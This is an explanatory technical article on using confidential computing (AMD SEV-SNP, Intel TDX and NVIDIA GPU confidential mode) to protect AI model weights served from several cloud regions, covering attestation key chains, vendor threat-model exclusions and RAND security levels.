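# Confidential computing for AI models deployed across cloud regions: what must still be trusted

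## What confidential computing protects, and from whom

Confidential computing is a way of running a program on someone else's computer so that the computer's owner cannot read the data being processed. Encryption has for decades protected data at rest on a disk and in transit across a network. Data in use, which is held in memory while a processor works on it, stayed exposed because an ordinary processor needs it in readable form, and anyone with enough privilege on the machine can read it too. *Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, 2026), a draft from the US standards institute NIST, presents confidential computing as the way to close that gap for AI in the cloud.

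A model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, are usually the AI asset most worth stealing. A thief who copies them gets the result of the whole training run without paying for it, and can run the model with none of its maker's restrictions. When a model answers a question, its weights, the question and the answer are normally all unencrypted while the machine processes them. Homomorphic encryption, which computes on data without decrypting it, would avoid this, but it is not yet practical at the scale and speed AI needs, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper on design principles by Pattern Labs and Anthropic. Protection during processing therefore has to come from hardware.

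*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among the developers that regard confidential computing as essential for their most capable models. The evidence it cites is weaker than that claim. It consists of a call by OpenAI to extend trusted computing to AI chips, a white paper that Anthropic co-wrote, and a Google DeepMind framework that specifies confidential computing for the highest-risk models. These are plans and designs, and none describes a running system.

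### The vocabulary

A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) is a part of a computer where the hardware shields memory and execution from the machine's operator and from other software. A *confidential virtual machine* (confidential VM) is a whole virtual machine, including its operating system, that runs inside a TEE. AMD calls its version SEV-SNP, and Intel calls its version TDX. The main component outside the TEE is the *hypervisor*, the cloud provider's software that runs and schedules virtual machines on a server. On an ordinary server, the hypervisor can read everything inside the virtual machines it runs.

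The *trusted computing base* is all the hardware, firmware and software that must work correctly for the protection to hold. Bartock and colleagues call an element "trusted" if another element relies on it for something critical, and "trustworthy" if it deserves that reliance. A long list of trusted components is therefore a weakness, because a fault in any of them could break the protection.

A *measurement* is a cryptographic hash of the software loaded into the TEE; changing one byte of the software changes the hash. In *attestation*, a TEE proves to a remote party what software it is running and on what hardware. To do this, the chip signs an *attestation report* that states the measurement and the firmware versions. The *verifier* is the party or service that checks the report and compares the measurement with a *reference value*, the hash it expects.

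A *hardware security module* (HSM) is a tamper-resistant device that stores cryptographic keys and uses them without releasing them unencrypted. A *key management service*, usually built on HSMs, controls who may use those keys. A *region* is a group of a cloud provider's data centres in one geographic area, which the provider runs largely independently of its other regions.

### One model in three regions

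Suppose a company serves its own model to customers on three continents, using servers rented from a cloud provider in Virginia, Frankfurt and Singapore. It stores the same encrypted weights in all three regions, and a server needs the key to use them. The company owns none of the buildings, servers or chips, and whenever the service is running, decrypted weights exist in three countries at once.

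Four parties have a stake in each of those servers. The company is the *model owner* and wants to keep the model's weights and architecture from both the cloud provider and the company's own customers. A customer, such as a German hospital that sends patient notes to Frankfurt, is a *data owner*. The hospital wants to keep its notes and the model's answers from the provider, and quite possibly from the model owner too.

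Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that protecting the weights and protecting the user's data are independent goals that need separate designs, and a system may meet only one of them. The hospital's goal is harder to meet. Attestation can show that the company's exact software is running in Frankfurt, but the hospital did not write that software, which might log every note. Unless the hospital can examine the code and match it to the measurement, it is still taking the company's word. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) describes a user who runs a personal assistant inside a TEE on Amazon's cloud and confirms by attestation that it is exactly the right software. The assistant then sends each prompt to an outside model, whose operator can read it. This happens even though the TEE is working correctly, because the hardware protects only what is inside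 the TEE and the program controls what leaves it.

The *cloud provider* contributes no secrets to the computation. It wants to host the service while assuring the other two that it cannot see their material. It also wants to keep control of its own machines, and chip makers have allowed for this. According to the white paper that introduced SEV-SNP (AMD, 2020), the hypervisor can always regain control of the processor or end a virtual machine, and the virtual machine cannot prevent it.

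The *chip vendor* doesn't need to see the weights or patient notes. It must keep the secret material behind its chips' signatures from everyone, including cloud providers, because anyone who held it could forge attestation reports.

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, a guide to such deployments, adds another role, the key-release authority, which holds the reference values and sets the policy for releasing model keys. The company in the example can take this role itself or leave it to the cloud provider. If it chooses the provider, it gives the party it was trying to exclude some control over the release of the keys.

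### From launch to the first secret

A new server in Frankfurt starts with an encrypted file and no key. It obtains the key roughly as follows.

1. The company orders a confidential VM and supplies a software image. The hypervisor sets memory aside and starts to load the image.
2. Trusted code from the chip vendor hashes the initial contents as they go in, which produces the measurement. The chip also gives the VM its own memory-encryption key, which the hypervisor never receives. The VM starts.
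3. Software inside the VM generates a fresh pair of keys, one public and one private, and contacts the company's key management service. The service replies with a request for attestation.
4. The VM hands its public key to the chip and asks for an attestation report. The signed report contains the measurement, the firmware versions and that public key.
5. A verifier checks that the signature leads back to the chip vendor through a chain of certificates, that the measurement equals the reference value, and that the firmware is recent enough.
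6. If every check passes, the key management service encrypts the model's key with the VM's public key and sends it. Only that VM has the private key to open it. The VM decrypts the weights inside protected memory and begins to serve.

The name for this last exchange is *attested key release*: a workload receives a key only after its attestation report passes a policy. Bartock and colleagues built a prototype along these lines, in which a cloud VM earns the key to an encrypted AI model and then runs the model on sample health data. (A large model also needs GPUs, and these have to come inside the protection as well.)

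Much of this traffic passes through the hypervisor. On Intel machines, the VM must send its report through the hypervisor to the component that adds the final signature, according to Intel's introductory white paper on TDX. The hypervisor can drop the report but cannot usefully alter it, because the processor has already attached a cryptographic check value that the signing component checks before signing.

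### The provider as adversary and as caretaker

Both chip vendors now assume that the hypervisor is hostile. For the two earlier versions of its technology, AMD assumed a hypervisor that was "benign but vulnerable", in the words of its white paper. For SEV-SNP, it assumes a malicious one that may collude with other components on the server. According to the technical primer *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), such a hypervisor can read and write any part of the host's memory, choose which physical memory backs the VM, inject interrupts, pause or copy the VM, and control every device presented to the VM.

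Encrypting a VM's memory does not fully protect it from the hypervisor. A hypervisor that cannot read an encrypted page can still save a copy and put it back later, so that the VM works on stale data. Under AMD's SEV-SNP, a VM that reads a private page must get either the value it last wrote there or an error. To enforce this, the hardware records the owner of each memory page in a table and blocks writes by anyone else.

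The cloud provider also controls physical access to the servers, and confidential computing offers much less protection against someone with tools and a running machine. Asad and colleagues point out that in most clouds one company both operates the hypervisor and hosts the hardware, and that the threat model treats the company as an adversary in the first role but trusts it in the second. An administrator with full remote control of the hypervisor counts as an adversary, and so does a technician handling a server that is switched off. The host of a running server counts as trusted, even though it could attach a probe to the memory.

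The split makes sense for defending against an intruder who has taken over the hypervisor or an employee abusing a remote login, since neither can easily reach the circuit board. It is far less useful against the provider as an institution, whether acting by choice or under a government's order. The provider also keeps some influence through software it supplies to the confidential VM.

### What the vendors exclude

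A threat model is a vendor's statement of which attacks a product should withstand. AMD and Intel publish theirs, and what they exclude matters because a vendor may decline to fix an excluded attack.

**Availability.** Neither vendor promises that a confidential VM will run. Intel says TDX is not designed to protect a VM against denial of service by the hypervisor, and AMD notes that a malicious hypervisor can always keep a guest from running. The provider in the example could quickly stop the VMs in all three regions, but doing so would not reveal the weights.

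A side channel leaks information through timing, shared caches or patterns of memory access, while the data stays encrypted. SEV-SNP offers optional protection against some side-channel attacks, but AMD leaves programmers to defend against many others and against fingerprinting, in which an attacker identifies a running program from its behaviour. AMD reasoned that the data is usually more sensitive than the program's identity.

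AMD has held to this position since. Its *SNPeek* bulletin, a response to a toolkit that traces side channels on production SEV-SNP machines, classes all the demonstrated techniques as known and out of scope, though it adds that newer processors have features that address some of them. AMD's *Quality-of-Service Feature Side Channels* treats another set of leaks the same way and recommends constant-time code, whose running time does not depend on secrets. Google's review of version 1.5 of Intel's TDX module also left leaks of memory access patterns out of its assessment, though it acknowledged side channels as a known risk.

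AMD and Intel claim different levels of protection against **invasive physical attacks**. AMD says its technology can block "cold boot" attacks, in which a thief analyses memory chips offline, but it excludes attacks on the memory bus while the VM is running. Intel's white paper goes further, claiming some defence against an attacker who captures, modifies or relocates memory contents on a live machine, but it excludes replay, in which the attacker physically restores old contents.

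In 2020, AMD justified excluding such physical attacks by saying that they are very complex and need considerable local access and resources. That justification weakens as the attacks become cheaper. After researchers read protected data off a DDR5 memory bus, AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) confirmed that the attack had worked but announced no mitigation, citing the table of threats in the 2020 paper. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* responds to a different physical attack in nearly the same words. AMD has nevertheless narrowed the exclusion slightly. Asad and colleagues report that its current firmware checks for one class of memory tampering at start-up and records the check in the attestation report.

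**Bugs in the workload.** AMD treats the VM as fully trusted and responsible for protecting itself, and Intel's security specification for Linux guests likewise places the software inside the VM in the trusted computing base. A flaw in the program that runs the model is as exploitable inside a TEE as outside one. Attestation does not help, because a measurement only identifies the software, so an image with a back door still produces a valid report. NVIDIA lists several dangers for AI workloads that its design does not cover: a malicious image from the model owner, vulnerable inference code, an application that logs its users' inputs, and a compromised administrator of attestation or key release.

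Everyone in the arrangement has to trust the chip vendor, which underlies all four exclusions. Asad and colleagues describe SEV-SNP as replacing trust in many parties with concentrated trust in one.

### What RAND's two highest levels ask

How much these exclusions matter depends on who is attacking. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, provides the most widely used scale for AI. It draws on interviews with some thirty experts and defines five security levels, each matched to a class of attacker. Confidential computing first appears at the fourth level.

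A system at Security Level 4 (SL4) can probably stop most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions. RAND assumes that each operation involves about 100 people with varied skills, who work for a year with a budget of up to $10 million and have a state's infrastructure and legal cover. The most capable countries can carry out more than a hundred of these a year. Security Level 5 (SL5) is cautiously defined as a system that one could "plausibly" claim stops most of the handful of operations that such countries rank highest. Each of these involves about 1,000 people, some with expertise years ahead of anything public, who work for several years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

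At SL4 RAND calls for confidential computing "when available" and sets three conditions:

- The TEE includes protection against physical attack.
- A key generated inside the TEE, and stored only there, encrypts the weights.
- The TEE runs only prespecified, audited and signed code, which can output the model's responses and cannot output the weights or the key.

The first condition requires a protection that the vendors exclude. RAND acknowledged that the GPU implementations of the time lacked it.

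The second condition is hard to reconcile with the three-region example. If the key never leaves the TEE that made it, TEEs in Virginia, Frankfurt and Singapore cannot all decrypt the same file. In attested key release, a key management service outside the TEEs instead sends one key to many of them. The condition could still hold if the HSM that guards the key counts as part of the protected environment, but RAND does not say that it does.

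The third is hard for software to meet. Elsewhere in its SL4 requirements, RAND doubts that popular machine-learning platforms would pass a strict security review, because they depend on so much other code.

RAND's SL4 also requires the weights to be kept in a protected setup, physically separate from the outside world. A cloud service must give the organisation's hardware at least a room of its own. RAND suspected that standard cloud offerings could not meet this requirement, though a "boutique" service might. The company with ordinary rented servers therefore fails to meet SL4 in all three regions, however well its attestation works.

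For SL5, RAND proposes a kind of HSM for machine learning that would hold the model weights as well as the keys. No such device existed at the time of the proposal. Its hardware would allow only inference and limited fine-tuning, inside a tamper-proof enclosure. RAND expected all production use to run on such devices and stated in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable.

Two years on, the hardware still falls short. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft from a non-profit task force that wants SL5 to be attainable by 2028 or 2029, notes that NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs depend on a TEE in the main processor for memory isolation and code verification, and that commercial threat models still exclude physical attacks. The draft is designed more for a developer whose AI does its own research in-house than for one that sells access to customers. It does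 not accommodate a public service in three rented regions, because it confines each enclave that holds weights to a single facility, on a network with no outside connections, and requires encrypted physical media for any transfer too large for the enclave's deliberately narrow link.

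## Hardware root keys and signed attestation reports

In practice, trusting a chip vendor means trusting that a few private keys have stayed secret. The owner of a key pair signs with the private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A *certificate* is a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular holder. The company in the example has never handled the chips it rents in Virginia, Frankfurt and Singapore, so its verifier starts from one public key it already accepts, the vendor's root, and follows certificates to the key that signed the attestation report. A thief with any private key on that path could forge a report for a program running on a laptop, and the key management service would send the laptop the key that decrypts the weights.

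### AMD's chain

AMD's chain has three levels and splits in two below the root.

| Key | What it signs | Location of the private key | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD Root Key (ARK) | Its own certificate, the certificates of the ASK and ASVK, and revocation lists | AMD's HSMs | RSA-4096 |
| AMD SEV Key (ASK) | VCEK certificates | AMD's certificate service | RSA-4096 |
| AMD SEV-VLEK Key (ASVK) | VLEK certificates | AMD's certificate service | RSA-4096 |
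| Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) | Attestation reports from one chip | That chip | ECDSA P-384 |
| Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) | Attestation reports from one cloud provider's chips | The provider's chips, from a seed that AMD keeps | ECDSA P-384 |

According to AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025), each product line has its own root key, except for two related lines that share one. AMD signs the root's certificate with the root key, so no higher authority vouches for it, and a verifier must already know which root to accept. Asad and colleagues recommend building a copy of the root into the verifier. A verifier that downloads the root for every check could accept a fake from anyone who controls its network connection.

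AMD rarely needs the root key, but its public web service needs constant access to the ASK because the service creates each VCEK certificate on request and stores none of them.

A request to that service contains only a chip's ID and a list of firmware versions. The service returns a certificate containing the right public key for that chip at those versions, without involving the chip. Each of AMD's Milan and Genoa server chips allows more than 500 million combinations of versions, so AMD can hardly have stored all the public keys in advance. It almost certainly keeps a secret for each chip from which it can compute them. That secret must be a copy of the secrets fused into the chip, or something equivalent, although Asad and colleagues write that only the fused secrets can produce a VCEK. Keeping it gives AMD no new power, since AMD could always use the ASK to certify a false key, but it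 gives a thief something to steal besides the ASK.

The *AMD Secure Processor*, a small separate processor on the server's main chip, computes the VCEK and signs reports with it. The main cores cannot read its internal state. A VM requests a report through an encrypted channel. Since October 2024 the hypervisor has also been able to request a report on a VM, and a field in the report shows which of them requested it, according to AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025). The hypervisor cannot sign anything itself, but it can set a flag that makes the chip fill the signature field with zeros, which leaves the VM without a usable report and therefore without keys.

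The report is about a kilobyte long. Its measurement is a running hash over the memory pages that the chip loads at launch, where D(n) is the value after n pages:

D(n+1) = SHA-384( D(n), hash of the next page, its address, its type, its permissions )

Loading the same pages in a different order gives a different measurement. The VM adds 64 bytes of its own data to the report. A public key is usually too long for that space, so the VM puts in a hash of the key, often combined with a random number from the verifier to prove that the report is fresh.

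A valid signature proves only that a genuine chip produced the report. The verifier must also check the measurement and confirm that the chip ID and firmware versions in the report match those in the VCEK certificate, and that the flag permitting debug commands is off.

### Intel's chain

On an Intel server, more of the chain is on the machine itself. According to *SoK*, a survey of confidential VMs in public clouds by Eisoldt, Küchenmeister and colleagues (2025), the TDX module (Intel's software for managing confidential VMs) writes a report with the measurements, the platform's security version and 64 bytes from the VM. Only the same machine can verify the report's check value, so a verifier elsewhere cannot use the report yet.

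The report then goes to the *quoting enclave*. An enclave is a small protected program built on SGX, Intel's older TEE technology. The quoting enclave checks the value and signs the report with its own attestation key. Intel calls the signed report, which outsiders can verify, a *quote*.

Three more links connect the quote to Intel:

- The quoting enclave generates its attestation key pair on the server when the provider sets it up.
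- A second enclave on the same server signs the public half of that pair with the *Provisioning Certification Key* (PCK).
- Intel signs the PCK's certificate, and that certificate leads back to Intel's own root.

The quote includes the certificates for the attestation key and the PCK. A verifier that already has Intel's root certificate can check each signature in turn, starting from that root.

AMD signs reports in a separate processor, while Intel signs them in an SGX enclave on the main one. TDX therefore depends on SGX. Anyone who extracted the attestation key from a quoting enclave could sign quotes for confidential VMs that do not exist, even if TDX itself had no flaw. Intel's design does record more about what happens after launch. Besides the launch measurement, a TDX machine has four registers that the VM's software can extend while it starts up and runs, whereas AMD's measurement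 stops at launch. (NVIDIA's GPUs have identity keys of their own, outside both chains.)

### A different secret for each firmware version

The two earlier generations of AMD's technology signed reports with one fixed key per chip. Shen and Qin (2026) explain why that failed in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*. The firmware version was only a number in the report. An attacker could install old firmware with a known vulnerability, extract the key, and sign reports that claimed any version. No update could fix this, because the key never changed.

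With SEV-SNP, AMD made the version part of the key. The method relies on a one-way hash function H, which is easy to compute and infeasible to reverse. If S(i) is the secret for firmware version i, then the secret for the version below it is

S(i−1) = H(S(i))

Suppose that versions run only from 0 to 5, and that the factory has burned a random root seed R into the chip's fuses. The seed is the secret for the highest version, and each hash goes down by one:

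- S(5) = R
- S(4) = H(R)
- S(3) = H(H(R))
- S(2) = H(H(H(R)))
- S(1) = H(S(2))
- S(0) = H(S(1))

In general, S(v) is R hashed 5 − v times.

The first code to run on the chip is the *boot ROM*, which is fixed in the silicon. If the firmware is at version 2, the boot ROM reads R, hashes it three times to get S(2), erases the values for versions 5, 4 and 3, and locks the seed before passing anything on. The firmware can hash S(2) to get S(1), and hash that to get S(0). To get S(3), it would have to reverse H to find an input whose hash is S(2). Anyone who holds R can derive all six values, from S(0) to S(5).

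If an attacker breaks into version 2 and copies S(2), they can forge reports for versions 0, 1 and 2. When AMD releases version 3, the same chip, with the same fuses, derives S(3), which the attacker cannot compute. A verifier that requires version 3 or later will therefore reject the forged reports, and no hardware needs replacing. This protection depends on the root seed staying secret, but Shen and Qin extracted it from first-generation SEV-SNP chips.

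AMD chained the secrets for each firmware version, instead of making them unrelated, because updated firmware sometimes needs the old ones. For example, a VM can request encryption keys that the chip derives from the VCEK, and data encrypted under version 1 must stay readable after the machine moves to version 2.

The real chain on Milan runs from 0 to 255, so version 2 is 253 hashes below the seed. Shen and Qin describe chains for three updatable layers: the bootloader, the SEV firmware and the processor's microcode. Each layer's secret is hashed once more, with a block of zeros in front of the input, to produce the top of the next layer's chain. Without the zeros, the value passed to the next layer would be H(S(v)), which equals S(v−1), and firmware one version older already has that value.

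### VCEK and VLEK

A VCEK identifies one physical chip, and Asad and colleagues note that some cloud providers dislike revealing which chip they are using. The VCEK also ties a workload to one machine. If a VM encrypts its disk with a key derived from the VCEK, no other server can decrypt the disk. In November 2022 AMD added the VLEK, which belongs to a cloud provider and works on many chips.

AMD creates a random 256-bit seed for each combination of provider and product line, according to AMD's *Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) Certificate Definition* (2023). To put the VLEK on a particular server, the provider sends AMD the chip's ID and the firmware version. AMD hashes the seed down to that version and encrypts the result so that only that chip can decrypt it. The provider then loads the encrypted package. The VLEK certificate contains the provider's ID instead of the chip ID found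 in a VCEK certificate. The ASVK signs the VLEK in AMD's document, although Eisoldt and colleagues put it under the ASK, so a verifier also needs the second branch of the chain.

Two servers with the same kind of chip and the same firmware version have the same VLEK, even if one is in Virginia and the other in Singapore, unless the provider has enrolled its regions with AMD under separate identities. The company in the example can therefore use a VLEK signature to identify the provider but not the machine.

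The VLEK does have one security advantage over the VCEK. A valid VCEK proves that a chip is genuine, but an attacker can buy a genuine chip. Someone with an AMD server at home could produce a valid VCEK-signed report, and the company's verifier would accept it unless the company keeps a list of acceptable chips. The home server could not produce a VLEK-signed report, because AMD prepares a VLEK for a chip only when an enrolled provider requests one.

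A thief who extracts a VCEK can impersonate one server, and a verifier can block that server by its ID. A thief who extracts a VLEK from any one server can impersonate all the provider's servers with that chip type and firmware version, and the company could not block the compromised server without also blocking the healthy ones. Asad and colleagues regard the two keys as equivalent apart from whether a verifier can identify the chip, but that holds only until somebody breaks a chip.

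The provider often makes this choice. The hypervisor can start a VM with the VCEK disabled, leaving only the VLEK available. On Amazon's cloud, VMs that share a physical server with other customers' VMs use a VLEK, according to AWS's *Attest an Amazon EC2 instance with AMD SEV-SNP*.

### Recovering from a flaw

When AMD fixes a security flaw in its firmware, it raises the security version number. Updated chips then derive new keys, AMD's service issues certificates for those keys on request, and verifiers raise the minimum version they accept.

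Only the last step stops the attacker. A VCEK certificate is valid for seven years, and AMD's fix does not revoke certificates for the flawed firmware version. AMD's certificate service will even issue new ones for that version. If a request omits the version number, the service treats it as zero and returns a genuine certificate for the oldest possible firmware. A verifier that checks signatures but sets no minimum version would accept that certificate.

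AMD's certificate revocation list can't single out one compromised chip. Asad and colleagues advise checking the list to make sure that nobody has revoked the VCEK. But the list uses the standard internet format, which identifies certificates by serial number, and AMD gives every VCEK certificate the serial number zero. The list can revoke an ASK, along with everything beneath it. To exclude a single chip, a verifier has to keep its own list of chip IDs.

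An AMD report contains several firmware versions, which complicates setting a minimum. The *current* version is the one now running. The *committed* version is the oldest one the chip can be rolled back to. The *reported* version determines the signing key. *AMD SEV-SNP Attestation* (Powell, 2022) gives the rule that connects them: reported ≤ committed ≤ current.

The firmware version a server runs and the version it reports can differ during an update. AMD gives the example of a server that starts with firmware 1.51.1, whose hypervisor provisionally installs 1.51.21 while VMs are running. Until the hypervisor commits the update, it can roll back only to 1.51.1, and the chip keeps signing with the old key. After committing, the hypervisor can no longer roll back, but it can keep the reported version at the older one for a while to give customers time to fetch the new certificates. A fully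 patched server may therefore fail a strict version check for some time, which matters to a company whose provider updates one region after another.

Powell, who presented AMD's design at a Linux conference, told verifiers to check the committed version when deciding whether a server has the fixes they need. Asad and colleagues recommend setting a minimum on the reported version, which is safer because compromised firmware could write any number into the committed field. The signature backs up the reported version, since compromised firmware could not sign with the key for a version whose secret it can't derive.

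Two other report fields cover problems that a minimum version check misses. The hypervisor can update firmware under a running VM, so a VM may have started on a vulnerable version and been exposed before the fix arrived. The report records the version at launch, which lets a verifier reject such a VM. The newest report format also lists which mitigations were active at launch and which are active now, because a particular protection may be off even on newer firmware.

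AMD tried to make the changeover easier by letting customers fetch certificates for firmware it has not yet released, but its specification is inconsistent about this. Under one chapter, customers can request any version number within the valid range, but according to the error table, the service refuses any version above the latest.

An Intel quote contains a platform security version too, so a verifier can set a minimum for Intel servers as well.

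### What a broken signature algorithm would allow

Raising version numbers works against stolen secrets, but not against a serious weakness in the signature algorithm, which would let an attacker calculate a private key from the public one. AMD signs its certificates with RSA and its reports with ECDSA, an elliptic-curve scheme, on the P-384 curve. Intel built its data-centre attestation on ECDSA with the smaller P-256 curve. A sufficiently large quantum computer would break all of these schemes.

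A break in RSA would be the worse one for AMD. Its root and intermediate certificates are public, so an attacker could work out the private key from either one and certify their own key as a VCEK. They could then sign a report with any measurement, without owning an AMD chip. With the root key, they could also sign revocation lists.

On AMD, a break in ECDSA alone would let an attacker work out private keys one at a time, either a VCEK for one chip at one firmware version or a VLEK for a provider's whole fleet of that chip type. New firmware would change the keys, but the attacker could repeat the calculation. On Intel, a break in ECDSA on P-256 would compromise every signature from the root to the quote.

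This concern became more pressing on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026) that researchers testing unreleased models had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics. Both companies plan to move their systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, years earlier than previously planned.

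Nobody outside the small group with access to the findings can therefore say whether RSA-4096 or the P-256 and P-384 curves are affected. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the network company Cloudflare, who had been briefed and advised assuming that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves. That would include every signature in both vendors' chains, but Prince was recommending caution and disclosed no details.

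Eight companies, including the cloud providers Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, backed a faster migration in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). AMD and Intel did not sign, though this is not evidence of what they plan to do. A cloud provider cannot replace a chip vendor's root key on its own, and AMD's January 2025 specifications define only RSA and ECDSA signatures for this chain.

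Some of the chain would be fairly easy to replace. AMD could create post-quantum root and intermediate keys, and verifiers could install the new root as a software update. The hash chain does not depend on RSA or elliptic curves, so firmware could in principle derive a post-quantum signing key from the same seed. But the report format would have to change, because the smallest signature in ML-DSA, NIST's main post-quantum signature standard, takes 2,420 bytes, about twice the size of an entire AMD report today.

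The boot ROM is a much harder problem because AMD cannot change it after manufacture. The ROM checks AMD's signature on the bootloader before running it. If that signature used a broken algorithm, whoever controls the server's flash memory could install forged firmware with any version number, and the ROM would give that firmware the secret for its declared version. A post-quantum signature on the report would not help, since the forged firmware could make that signature too. AMD also binds the root's public key to each device, and root certificates last 25 years, so one issued in 2021 stays valid until 2046. If a chip's boot check were broken, the practical remedy would be to stop accepting that chip.

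Building a post-quantum check into the next boot ROM also carries a risk. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an AI-assisted attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. No production system used HAWK, but a vendor that had already built it into silicon could not have removed it. The US National Security Agency now urges operators of sensitive systems to make sure they can change algorithms, as Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, but this is hardest to do in a boot ROM.

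The company in the example can deal with one part of this without waiting for AMD or Intel. Attackers can't use forged reports until they are able to forge them, but they can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it later, and the agency warns that adversaries are already recording it. The VM's public key protects the model's key on its way to Frankfurt. If that public key is RSA or elliptic-curve, an attacker who recorded the exchange could eventually recover the key to the weights. The VM can use a post-quantum key instead. Such keys are much longer, but the report only has to hold a hash of the key, which still fits in 64 bytes.

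## Extending protection from the processor to GPUs

Once the VM in Frankfurt has the model's key, it can decrypt the weights, but an ordinary processor is far too slow to serve a large model. The VM therefore has to send the weights, and then every prompt, to GPUs. SEV-SNP and TDX encrypt the VM's part of the server's main memory, but a GPU has its own memory and receives data over PCIe, the standard link between a processor and its add-on devices.

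Disks and network cards can store or forward encrypted data without reading it, but a GPU has to compute on the data it receives. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a study of NVIDIA's H100, point out that weights and prompts must therefore be unencrypted in the GPU's memory. In the GPU's normal mode, the server's administrators can read that memory over PCIe. Someone with physical access can also record the traffic on the link with the bus analysers that engineers use for debugging.

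### Two ways to include an accelerator

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two designs for bringing an accelerator (a GPU or another AI chip) inside the protection.

With *native support*, the accelerator has its own TEE. It isolates its memory, decrypts data on arrival, encrypts results before they leave, and produces an attestation report. In one version, only the accelerator can obtain the key to the weights, so the processor just forwards encrypted data and needs no TEE. In the other, a TEE on the processor decrypts the weights and encrypts them again for the accelerator. NVIDIA's GPUs work the second way, so any weakness in the processor's TEE, such as SEV-SNP or TDX, also threatens the data on the GPU.

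The alternative is to *attach* an accelerator to the processor's TEE without using the accelerator's own confidential-computing features. Either the hardware allows only the TEE to access the accelerator, or the whole VM, including the accelerator, is treated as the TEE. The paper calls this design "not airtight" because data travels to the accelerator unencrypted.

The paper cites the H100 as its example of native support and does not classify Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. It says both companies offer confidential computing on processors, but that protection does not automatically extend to accelerators. Before using TPUs or Trainium, the company in the example would need to check whether the chip produces its own attestation report and encrypts its link to the processor.

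### NVIDIA's design, step by step

NVIDIA introduced confidential computing with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100. The white paper by Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, and the study by Gu and colleagues together give this sequence:

1. The operator switches the GPU into confidential mode, which takes effect at the next reset.
2. The GPU starts up, accepting only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. It sets aside a protected region of its memory and raises a firewall against the host.
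3. NVIDIA's driver, running inside the confidential VM, opens a session with the GPU's firmware using SPDM, an industry protocol for authenticating devices. A Diffie-Hellman key exchange gives both sides a shared secret that an eavesdropper cannot work out.
4. Both sides derive separate keys from that secret for different kinds of traffic. An H100 uses 44 of them.
5. A verifier checks the GPU's certificates and attestation report.
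6. If the checks pass, software in the VM marks the GPU as ready, and programs can run on it.

The GPU's identity comes from a *Device Identity Key*, which NVIDIA fuses into each chip during manufacture. A chain of certificates connects this key to NVIDIA's root. The GPU signs reports with a separate *attestation key*. It derives this key from a fused secret and measurements of its firmware, and certifies it with the identity key.

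As with AMD's VCEK, different firmware therefore produces a different signing key. But the identity key stays the same, so a thief who extracted it could certify false attestation keys no matter what firmware NVIDIA released later. The remedy would be to revoke that GPU's certificate. NVIDIA runs an online service that reports the revocation status of each certificate in the chain, whereas AMD's revocation list cannot single out one chip.

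The GPU's attestation report contains 64 measurement records and identifies the driver and firmware versions. The verifier downloads NVIDIA's signed reference values for those versions and rejects the GPU if any measurement differs. A successful check shows that the GPU is running what NVIDIA released. Outsiders have a much harder time judging whether the release is sound, because most of the firmware is closed source.

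The GPU cannot read the VM's private memory, so data travels through a *bounce buffer*, an area of ordinary memory that both can reach. Software in the VM encrypts the data and writes it to the buffer, and the GPU fetches it and decrypts it inside its protected region. The encryption method, AES-GCM, adds a tag that reveals any alteration, and both sides keep a message counter so that replaying an old message fails.

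Gu and colleagues tested what the host could still see in the H100's confidential mode. They scanned the GPU's 16-megabyte window of control registers and found that 99.78% of the fields returned zero. Another 1,042 returned values, and NVIDIA has not documented what all of them do. The driver's commands were encrypted, but their queue information was not, which might let a malicious host reorder, repeat or drop commands. Timing also revealed some information about the size of larger transfers.

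None of these leaks exposed weights or prompts. But the researchers could not fully examine the path that carries this data, because it runs through closed parts of CUDA, NVIDIA's software for programming GPUs.

One of NVIDIA's stated goals is to stop devices spliced into the PCIe or main-memory bus from leaking data. The processor has to provide that protection on the memory bus, but AMD's threat model excludes such attacks on a running machine. Nertney and Mandakolathur also exclude "sophisticated physical attacks" on the GPU.

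### Tying the two reports together

A GPU report shows that a genuine GPU is in confidential mode, but not which VM is using it. A processor report identifies the VM's software but has no built-in entry for a GPU. If the company's key management service checks the two reports separately, it may accept a pair that came from different machines.

An attacker in Frankfurt could start the company's genuine image in a confidential VM, attach a GPU in normal mode, and supply a report from a protected H100 elsewhere. The VM and GPU reports would both be valid, so the service would release the key. Unless the image checks its own GPU first, it would then load the weights into memory that the attacker can read. Attaching a protected GPU to an ordinary VM also exposes the weights, because the attacker can read them in the VM's memory before they reach the GPU.

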